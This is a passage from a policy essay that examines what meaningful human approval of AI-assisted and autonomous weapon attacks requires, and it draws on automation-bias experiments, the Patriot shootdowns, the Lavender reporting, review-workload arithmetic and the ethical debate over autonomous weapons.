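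| A hundred targets approved with one click | No, if each target needs its own decision | Yes, if the approval allows 100 engagements and sets the area and time | Yes |
| Target that moves after approval | Yes, while sensors keep track of it and the approval is still valid | Yes, until it leaves the area | Yes |
| Civilians who join the target after approval | Yes, unless the approval set a harm limit that the attack would now exceed | Yes, with the same exception | Yes |

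If approving deployment counts as the final decision, the requirement permits every case and treats an ordinary missile the same as a swarm that attacks whatever it finds. The other two readings give different results mainly for automatic defence, the radar-hunting weapon and the swarm, because in each of those the weapon itself picks the target.

**Heat-seeking missiles.** *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that the US definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is so broad that it might include heat-seeking missiles and naval mines. Heat-seeking missiles would be a serious problem for a rule about who steers the weapon, because no human steers them after launch. They meet a target-approval rule as long as a human picked the aircraft.

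**Automatic defence.** Target approval works worst for automatic defence. The Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds, and a human operator certifies the target before it fires. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that the human "just presses the button", with so little time that the task approaches the limits of human reaction. The system would formally comply with target approval, but the operator adds little judgement. An exemption is more honest, and drafters can make it narrow. The first edition of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), exempted automatic defence from senior review, but not if the weapon selected humans as targets. The 2023 edition limits the exemption to "materiel targets", but an aircraft with a crew is also materiel. An exemption limited to defence against incoming missiles, rockets and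 shells would make a fatal mistake less likely.

Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, has existed since around 1990. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that older weapons of this kind behave predictably because their tracking is simple. A radar signal is a much narrower target description than "military vehicle", but it doesn't show who lives next to the radar or whether the enemy has put the radar on a hospital roof. An officer can accept that risk responsibly only if somebody has studied the area, which is a good reason to keep the area small.

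**Lost links.** Jamming, hills and distance can all cut a drone off from its operator, so a rule for attack drones has to treat lost links as routine. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and continue after losing the radio signal, according to Just Security. Under target approval, a drone may finish an attack on a target that a human picked, but it may not look for another one. The 2012 edition of the directive had nearly the same rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The 2023 edition dropped it, and Schiff's bill would bring back a version of it. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, select and attack a target without operator contact. Target approval would forbid this even if jamming left no other way to strike.

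A lost link also prevents the operator from calling off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the launcher after the signal drops. A short expiry time reduces this danger, because the drone must abort if it hasn't reached the target within, say, three minutes. Some strikes that would have succeeded would also be aborted, and the military would have to decide how many of these it could accept.

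**Swarms.** Target approval doesn't require one pilot per drone. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software could take over much of the flying and searching while the commander kept that decision. But one commander might not be able to keep up with a hundred drones. If they found targets faster than she could look at them, some would have to wait, and that delay is the main drawback of target approval for a swarm. Bounded approval would avoid the delay, but she would have to decide before seeing any of the targets.

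One new AI tool is meant to give US commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). Software that fast makes it tempting to approve targets in batches, perhaps a hundred with one click. The ban on approving types of target doesn't prevent this, because all hundred may be particular buildings or vehicles. One click can also represent very different amounts of work. A commander who signs the list after a week of reviewing each entry has made a hundred decisions, while one who accepts it ten seconds after first seeing it has given each target a tenth of a second on average.

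A bright-line rule can require a separate log entry for each target, with the officer's name and the time she opened the file, though it can't measure how much thought she gave the decision. At 30 seconds per target, a hundred targets would take 50 minutes. The log wouldn't prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt, but it would at least let investigators see when an approval took almost no time.

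The facts behind an approval can change before the attack, even if the target stays still. An approval given this morning to attack a bridge doesn't account for the school bus crossing it now, whereas if a drone keeps a moving launcher in view along an empty road, the important facts may not have changed. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, but somebody has to notice the bus. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon should stop or ask an operator if it can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and "other relevant" constraints. Software can check time and area more easily than the number of people on a bridge, so an approval with a harm limit is of little use unless a person or a reliable sensor watches the target until the end.

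Inspectors usually can't tell from the hardware which reading a military follows. Anduril's Altius drone can execute a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to engage, according to Just Security. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between attacks that a human authorizes and attacks that AI executes, depending on the mission. After a 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked autonomously, which the manufacturer disputed. A record of who approved which target would have settled much of that dispute. The commitment therefore has to govern each use of a weapon, and militaries have to show compliance with logs.

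### Whether "the loop" is the wrong concept

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop describing human control in terms of "the loop". The Pentagon's own policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* observed.

One of DiNapoli's objections is that whether a person is in the loop depends on where the speaker draws it. The Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter, and Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, compared the pilot's role to calling plays in football. If the pilot calls a play and a drone then attacks a radar, Baker would say the pilot was in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has described a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, so he and Baker could disagree about the label even if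 they agreed on every fact about the attack.

Asking exactly what the human approved avoids most of this confusion. The pilot may have approved an attack on that radar, on any radar in the valley for the next ten minutes, or only the drone's part in the mission. A log can record which of these it was without anyone having to settle where the loop begins.

DiNapoli's second objection is that "in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the human's contribution. Someone who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who studies the evidence. The objection is correct, and specifying the unit of approval doesn't resolve it, because an officer can approve a single target as thoughtlessly as a hundred.

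He also argues that the loop draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed the system. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Much of the control over a weapon similarly lies with whoever chooses its training data, sets its confidence threshold or lays out its display. DiNapoli therefore prefers a test that can apply from development to use. By that test, human control is generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes.

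But spreading control across design, tasking and use doesn't remove the need for a last point of refusal, when someone who knows about the particular attack can still prevent it. Suppose engineers tested a seeker carefully, lawyers approved the weapon and a planner drew a sensible search area. They all shaped the weapon's attack on a launcher, but none of them knew that a family had just stopped beside it to change a tyre. If nobody could refuse the attack after the planner had finished, it would go ahead without anyone having judged it.

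Three of the four definitions of meaningful human control that DiNapoli compares require an ability to intervene, which he considers too narrow and at odds with what states already do. His objection works against a rule that every weapon must have an abort button, since a pilot can't call back a heat-seeking missile. But it doesn't rule out requiring a last point of refusal, because that can come before launch, when the pilot is looking at the aircraft and can still hold fire.

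In practice, these kinds of approval differ mainly in how much the person knows at her last chance to refuse. Under target approval she knows about the particular target. Under bounded approval she knows the limits and whatever reconnaissance has shown of the area, and under deployment approval she may know only what the weapon can do. The best argument for making the decision as close to the attack as time allows is that she will know more about what she is approving.

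It can also make her easy to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", where the operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the *McCain*'s crew did at first. A log that records only her name and the time would make the problem worse. The log should also preserve what was on her screen and how long she had to look at it, so that investigators can tell whether the fault lay in her decision or in the display.

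## When a human approval is a real decision

An officer's approval of an attack is a real decision only if she would probably have refused a wrong target, whichever of the three readings of "final decision" a rule adopts. A log can show that she approved the attack, but not whether she would have refused if the truck in the file had been a milk tanker. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. If reviewers approve whatever the software proposes, the software controls the kill chain, even though a person approves each attack.

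### Five conditions

Human Rights Watch holds that decision-makers need training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark, defines human agency as the capacity to foresee what a system will do, to deliberate in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. Neither list includes protection for an officer who refuses. With that added, an approval is more than a formality only if the officer has enough time, independent information, an understanding of the system's errors and the authority to refuse, and faces no penalty for refusing.

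Of the things that make an approval a real decision, time is the easiest to measure. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on AI recommendations that she can't fully audit but must answer for. Some of this time pressure comes from the enemy and some from the army's own choice of a faster method. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't create time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping checks.

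Plenty of time doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. In August 2021, a US drone strike near Kabul airport killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in and around a car that US forces believed was carrying a bomb. The intelligence behind the strike included eight hours of drone video, which US forces misinterpreted, according to *Out of three or four in a room*.

Independent information means evidence that doesn't come from the recommendation. If the officer sees only a map pin, the word "launcher" and a confidence score, she has nothing to check them against. She needs the video, or a report from another source. She may also need to know what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that a list of AI-generated targets can narrow the choice so much that the reviewer never sees other targets or the option of not striking.

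The officer also has to know where the software tends to fail. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, Maven's image recognition was at first trained mainly on data from the American campaign in Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. A reviewer who didn't know this would have had no particular reason to doubt a high-confidence label in an image of a Ukrainian road.

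Assaad and Dorsey insist that people must keep the authority to override or question recommendations, especially when time is short. But formal authority means little if it is hard to use. If approving a target takes one click, while refusing one takes a written explanation and a call to a colonel who wants more targets by noon, an officer who is unsure will tend to approve.

### Experiments on following AI advice

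Researchers have tested for automation bias and its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn reported the first large experiment on the question in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify partly hidden aircraft in pictures as their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the participant then received an opinion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change the answer.

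Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People who knew least about AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after its advice. That chance peaked at 25 percent for people with a little more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people trust it more than knowing nothing does. But the measure includes changes for the better as well as for the worse, so it reflects reliance on the advice more than error.

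Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had "extensive testing and training" (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent).

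Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of all trials, and Kahn and her co-authors conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably too high, because they counted a rejection whenever someone received correct advice and didn't switch answers. That count seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch, since the 516 cadet trials they analysed almost exactly match the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent ≈ 519).

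Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested a replica of a military decision-support system on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but stressed that this is a single study with clear limitations.

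According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. Explanations can also make people more trusting without making them more accurate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. And soldiers who trust software slightly less than they trust a human analyst may still miss most of the errors of both.

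*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which trainee officers watched video clips and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried a correct AI-style label, some a wrong one and some none. In the first round, held in August 2024 with 54 participants, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the picture was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred it for a second group of 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still made no significant difference. With only 27 people, the second round could easily have missed a moderate effect.

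Pilots in a civilian experiment behaved differently. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested how they chose an airport for a diverted flight. In one scenario the AI recommended Hanover, a poor choice because of the traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who received a recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. The groups were tiny, but the difference was statistically significant.

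The tasks may explain the difference. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and the Australian trainees could see the person they might shoot. The pilots got the recommendation first and had to think of the fact that counted against it themselves. An officer reviewing a list of AI-generated targets is in a position more like the pilots'. None of the experiments tested a reviewer several hours into a shift, after hundreds of correct recommendations. Automation bias should be worst then, because earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

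### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures. The systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe failed, and the units routinely relied on the automated settings.

In the Tornado case, the operator had less than ten seconds, which was too little time to question what the system displayed. The Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a deliberate step before a missile could fire. The second accident still happened, when a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, while the system was in a mode in which this order automatically started an engagement. According to the history that Americans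 for Responsible Innovation quotes, he either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

The Army had added a human step to address a shortage of time, but the next failure came from a poor understanding of the system. The director had the authority to hold fire and did not realise he was giving it up.

Distrusting a machine can also get people killed. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and her co-authors note that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own wrong judgement. Training reviewers simply to distrust software would make this kind of mistake more likely.

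### Lavender and the dispute over 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation of Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Its sources were Israeli intelligence officers. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, Lavender flagged tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups, and officers spent about 20 seconds on each before a strike. In many cases they checked only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the identifications were wrong. One officer said he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp.

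The Israeli military replied that month that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it didn't use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, says that the military's procedures include safeguards and promote critical use of such systems. Kahn and her co-authors consider the report of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the outcome to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*. Global Security Review rejects the broader idea that strikes are approved in seconds without meaningful review.

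The two sides agree that people formally approved the targets but disagree about how much checking came first. Outsiders can't resolve this because the military hasn't released its review records. Part of the disagreement may also arise because the two sides are describing different steps. A 20-second final look after an analyst has spent an hour on the file is very different from 20 seconds of review in total.

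If Kahn and her co-authors are right, a different remedy is needed. Training might reduce automation bias, which is a reviewer's mistake. But a commander who knows that a list contains errors and orders staff to act on it anyway has made a policy choice, and better-trained reviewers won't undo it unless they can refuse.

### What is known about Iran

The US military has openly described using AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Human Rights Watch cites news reports that the military used Maven, combined with Anthropic's Claude, to pick out priority targets and help select munitions. Kahn and her co-authors cite reporting that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The strike rate the Pentagon's chief AI officer described works out to about 500 targets to approve each day.

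Much less is known about the approvals themselves. The Pentagon hasn't published how long reviewers spent on each target, how many they refused or how often the software was wrong. Some critics blame over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. Without those figures, neither these critics nor the Pentagon's defenders can show how much the reviews accomplished.

The worst known error was a US strike on a school in Minab that killed nearly 200 civilians. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes the strike to what appears to be faulty historical data, and so to human rather than machine error. It also describes AI tools as "almost certainly" involved in tracking, modelling or choosing weapons for the target. Outdated data is hard for a reviewer to catch, because if she checks the software's output against the same database, the two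 will agree. She would need a recent picture of the building or someone who knew its current use.

### Reviewing 1,000 targets a day

AI makes the workload much larger. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. If a large campaign produced 1,000 a day, one person could review them all in about 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 500 hours, which would require 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

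Now suppose 10 percent of the targets on the list are wrong. The number of wrong targets left after review is the length of the list times the share that is wrong times the share of wrong targets that reviewers miss. If reviewers never refuse a correct target, the results are as follows.

| Wrong targets that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved per day | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|
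| 0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 25% | 75 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

Even reviewers who caught 80 percent of the errors would approve 600 wrong targets in a 30-day month. The West Point result counts only the times when a cadet switched from a different answer to the AI's wrong one. It leaves out the times when the cadet and the AI made the same mistake, so it doesn't belong in the table as evidence that trained officers would catch about 92 percent of errors. Shared mistakes could be common, because cadets got only 77 percent of the practice rounds right, with no time limit and nothing hidden.

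Nobody has published the detection rate for 20-second or 30-minute reviews in combat, so the benefit of a longer review is unknown, though the staff time it requires is easy to calculate. That staff time looks manageable, at least for planned attacks. Kahn and her co-authors report that a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Assigning 63 people to check the results would offset only a small part of that reduction. But when a launcher may drive off in ten minutes, requiring a 30-minute review has the same effect as refusing the attack.

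A more accurate list would also help, even if it made reviewers lazier. If 2 percent of 1,000 targets were wrong and reviewers caught only a tenth of the errors, 18 wrong targets would remain, compared with 40 if 10 percent were wrong and reviewers caught 60 percent. An army that wants fewer mistakes should therefore test the software as well as review the targets carefully.

### Ways to make the decision real

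**Minimum review times.** In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive this requirement when necessary for a mission, if they notified Congress, and the proposal would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay. The group based the number on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. In less than about three seconds people understand almost nothing of what they see, and after about seven seconds extra time helps less.

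A five-second window would stop a weapon from going straight from detection to firing, and it would make human approval the default. It might catch a gross error, such as targeting a friendly aircraft that the operator already knows is there, but it wouldn't leave time to open a second source. One person could approve a list of 1,000 targets in 83 minutes, spending a quarter of the time per target that made Lavender notorious. The group says that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an operator has ten seconds or less, and it calls five seconds a precondition for oversight rather than a guarantee. The exemption for defensive systems would probably cover Patriot, the group's main example of what goes wrong.

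A longer minimum review time, such as ten minutes, would do more good for planned targets. But it would measure only how long a file was open, and a reviewer can open ten files at once or leave the desk.

If a second reviewer is added and each reviewer independently catches half of the errors, 25 of 100 wrong targets get past both, compared with 50 for a single reviewer. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same things, as two officers will if they look at the same label and the same old photograph. Each may also relax because the other is checking. It would be better to give the second reviewer the raw evidence without the AI's conclusion and ask what she sees, much as the cadets had to answer before they got advice. This would catch many misidentifications, but it would double the labour and would not catch an error in a database that both reviewers rely on.

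**Planted test cases.** The most direct way to test whether reviewers would refuse wrong targets is to show them some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately impairing an AI system's output and checking whether operators notice. In its hypothetical military example, operators should find the mistakes by comparing the AI's analysis with other data, and those who miss obvious mistakes may be relying on the AI too much. If many operators miss the same errors, the military could change its procedures, for instance by requiring a checklist.

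The drills provide the detection rate missing from the calculation above. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, that rate is 60 percent, give or take 14 percentage points. The drills should also include correct targets, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test of error-catching must also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

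Drills have two weaknesses. They contain only errors that the testers thought of, so they might include a mislabelled truck but not a school that an old database listed as a military building. A false target planted in a live system could also lead to a real strike. To prevent that, the software would have to block every planted case from reaching a weapon, even if all the reviewers approved it, or the military would have to run the drills on a copy of the system.

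**Recorded reasons.** A reviewer who must write down why she approved a target has to find a reason, and investigators can later check it. The requirement works best if she has to name a piece of evidence other than the AI's recommendation, which would expose approvals based only on a label. It wouldn't catch a sincere misreading like the one in Kabul, where the analysts could have given many reasons. At one minute per target, writing reasons for 1,000 targets a day would add nearly 17 hours of work, and tired staff would soon paste in the same sentence or have software write it. The form should ask as much of someone who approves as of someone who refuses, so that approving isn't easier.

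Refusals are easy to count. A unit that has approved 10,000 AI recommendations without refusing any either has extremely accurate software or isn't checking. But a higher refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers are checking carefully. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets on a list are wrong. A reviewer who refused 10 percent of the list at random would match the share of wrong targets, but she would catch only about 10 of them and reject about 90 good ones. If commanders set a quota for refusals, they would get a similar result. The rate is more useful for deciding where to investigate, for example when it drops sharply as the number of targets rises, or when one officer refuses far more often than colleagues who see similar files.

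That officer may be the only one doing the job properly. If her commander reassigns her because she slows the list down, the refusal rate will fall, and everyone who stays will have learned that refusing can get them reassigned. An inspector outside the chain of command should therefore be able to see how many refusals there were and what happened to the people who refused.

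## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision

Philosophers and lawyers developed most of the arguments about human control by considering hypothetical weapons. Human Rights Watch (2014) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". In 2026, journalists reported two attacks in Ukraine in which drones may have chosen their own targets and killed people, so we can now compare some of the arguments' premises with real events.

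### Two attacks in Ukraine

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front two years earlier in a "Terminator mode", in which they found and attacked people by themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The test was near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything it sees will be killed" and reports that he said the drones sent back no video. His company hasn't repeated the trial.

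The evidence for this test is weak because it comes from one man, who sells drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed his account and says officially that it doesn't field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. His claim is plausible, because the technology isn't unusual. But nobody could watch the strikes through the drones' cameras, so we can't learn from the test how well the software distinguished soldiers from anyone else in the area.

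The second attack is better documented. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been working without an operator. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused with no human in the loop.

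The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly good. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's findings, says the drones had no antennas and none in the group of about six was transmitting. Missing antennas alone would prove little, since both armies also steer some drones through fibre-optic cable. But Ukrainian experts also opened an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer and found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The main weakness is that Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war, did the forensic work. They showed reporters two other drones from the attack, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

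It is less clear that software decided what to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone to a specific gas station, where it was supposed to pick out a propane tank, but it failed to get around a nearby building. If a human chose that gas station, the attack may have met even the strictest reading of the requirement, target approval, under which a human must pick the target but software may guide the weapon onto it. An operator who had only approved the target before launch could not have turned the drone away, though one watching through the camera might have.

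### Responsibility

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. His argument has three steps:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
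2. Nobody can fairly answer for a crime that an autonomous weapon commits. Its designers built it to act in ways they couldn't predict, the commander didn't control its choice, and it makes no sense to punish a machine.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow argues that the least we owe an enemy is for someone to accept responsibility for killing them. Otherwise, he writes, we treat them "like vermin".

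The second step is weaker, especially the part about the commander. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare the machine to a child soldier. A child may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adult who armed him is, because it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it. They add that people may sometimes die without anyone being to blame. If a well-built bridge collapses in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years, the engineers did nothing wrong, and the collapse doesn't make building bridges immoral. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does.

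Sparrow's defenders can reply that moral responsibility does little good if no court enforces it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably and out of sight is unlikely to be prosecuted. The gap is serious, but a legislature could close it by punishing recklessness instead of requiring someone to approve each target.

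Sparrow's own argument is also narrower than people often assume. It concerns machines that act on reasons of their own, and he thinks "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Neither drone in Ukraine acted on reasons of its own. Whoever programmed and launched the Molniya is an obvious candidate for blame, but identifying that person is difficult in practice. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The minicomputers in Zaporizhzhia showed what the drones had been trained to attack, but the published findings don't name the person who launched them.

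A log naming the officer who gave approval would help a great deal in assigning responsibility, and it could record approval of attacks within set limits as easily as approval of a single target. Responsibility is therefore a good reason to have a named person behind every attack, but a weak reason to require a separate decision on each target.

### Dignity

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if they made no more mistakes than soldiers and someone was always accountable for them. Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, argues that nobody may delegate the use of lethal force to a machine unless humans determine that it is legitimate "in each and every case". Heyns (2017) accepts that humans remain in the wider decision-making loop when they activate such a weapon, but points out that a computer then determines whom to attack and when. The objection rests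 on the idea that a person deserves to have another person consider whether there is good reason to kill him. On this view, software can't do so because it can only match patterns, and an attack without that consideration wrongs even a lawful target.

But ordinary war doesn't meet this standard either. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider the men in it individually, and may not know how many there are. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this distinction illusory.

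A defender could answer that the gunner has at least judged that this trench is worth attacking now. Sparrow's 2007 article also accepts the awkward implication for landmines, which he condemns partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. But the answer about the gunner weakens the conclusion. If a "case" is an attack rather than a person, then an officer who approves attacks on one field for one hour has arguably made the determination that Asaro wants, although an officer who sends a weapon out for a month against anything it recognises has not.

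By Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones at Bakhmut attacked whoever was there, which is close to what these critics fear. Zaporizhzhia is a poor example because the three people who died weren't the target, and they would have been shown no more respect if a human pilot had killed them by flying badly. The dignity argument also doesn't apply to shooting down a missile, because nobody is inside it.

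### Whether the law already requires a human

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that the law already requires a person to judge every attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. Critics add that these duties require judgement that cannot be reduced to a formula. The philosopher Leonard Kahn, for example, holds that "there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant". Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law treats each attack as the result of a discrete decision, whereas in a swarm the decision to kill emerges from many sensors and machines.

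The argument is weakest where it moves from *who* must judge to *when* they must judge. In 2018 the United States described to UN delegates an autonomous weapon that could operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and compared it to artillery fire on an area. The officer who chose the complex would have judged it a lawful target, and if everything inside was military, it wouldn't much matter which building the weapon hit. Some also dispute the claim that machines can't do the judging. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument that autonomous weapons are wrong because moral reasoning can't be codified, and denies that they are morally problematic in principle.

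However, facts can change after the officer has judged, so the claim that planning was enough weakens as the search goes on longer and the area gets busier. The law of war therefore firmly supports limits on time and place. It gives much less support to requiring approval of each target, so a state that wants that rule will have to adopt it as policy.

### One fault in many attacks

Every copy of a program can make the same mistake, while soldiers make different ones. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, each with a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong target. If the mistakes are independent, about ten attacks will go wrong, and the chance of more than 20 going wrong is less than 1 in 500. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that the software has a fault that makes every attack hit the wrong target, and that it otherwise works perfectly. The average number of mistakes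 is still ten, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 1,000 attacks will go wrong.

One objection is that people share faults too, for instance when they all rely on the same outdated database. Another is that a programmer can correct all the copies of a program at once, which is much faster than retraining an army.

But somebody has to notice the fault before anyone can correct it. If the drones send back no video, as happened near Bakhmut, the hundredth attack may repeat the error of the first. The fault would probably be noticed sooner if a person looked at every target, or if an officer could approve only five attacks before someone checked the results. This is a good argument for the cap in bounded approval. The cap would have to apply to the whole force, because 200 officers with five attacks each could still repeat the fault 1,000 times.

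A fault could also start or widen a war. Small Wars Journal compares the danger to a "flash crash", in which automated trading drives a market down within minutes. If one side fields swarms that attack without approval, the other has a reason to automate its response, and a false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before either government understood what was happening. There is no combat evidence for this, since both incidents in Ukraine took place in a full-scale war and neither is known to have involved two autonomous systems reacting to each other. The possible harm is still great enough to take the danger seriously. The danger comes mainly from weapons that fire back at the other side's territory or forces, and much less from those that only shoot down incoming weapons.

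### Frightened soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the main moral case against the requirement. He argues that fear and anger lead soldiers to shoot people they shouldn't. A machine has no life of its own to protect, so it could wait for certainty before firing, and it may have better sensors. Arkin concludes that using machines is justified if fewer people would die than if soldiers were used.

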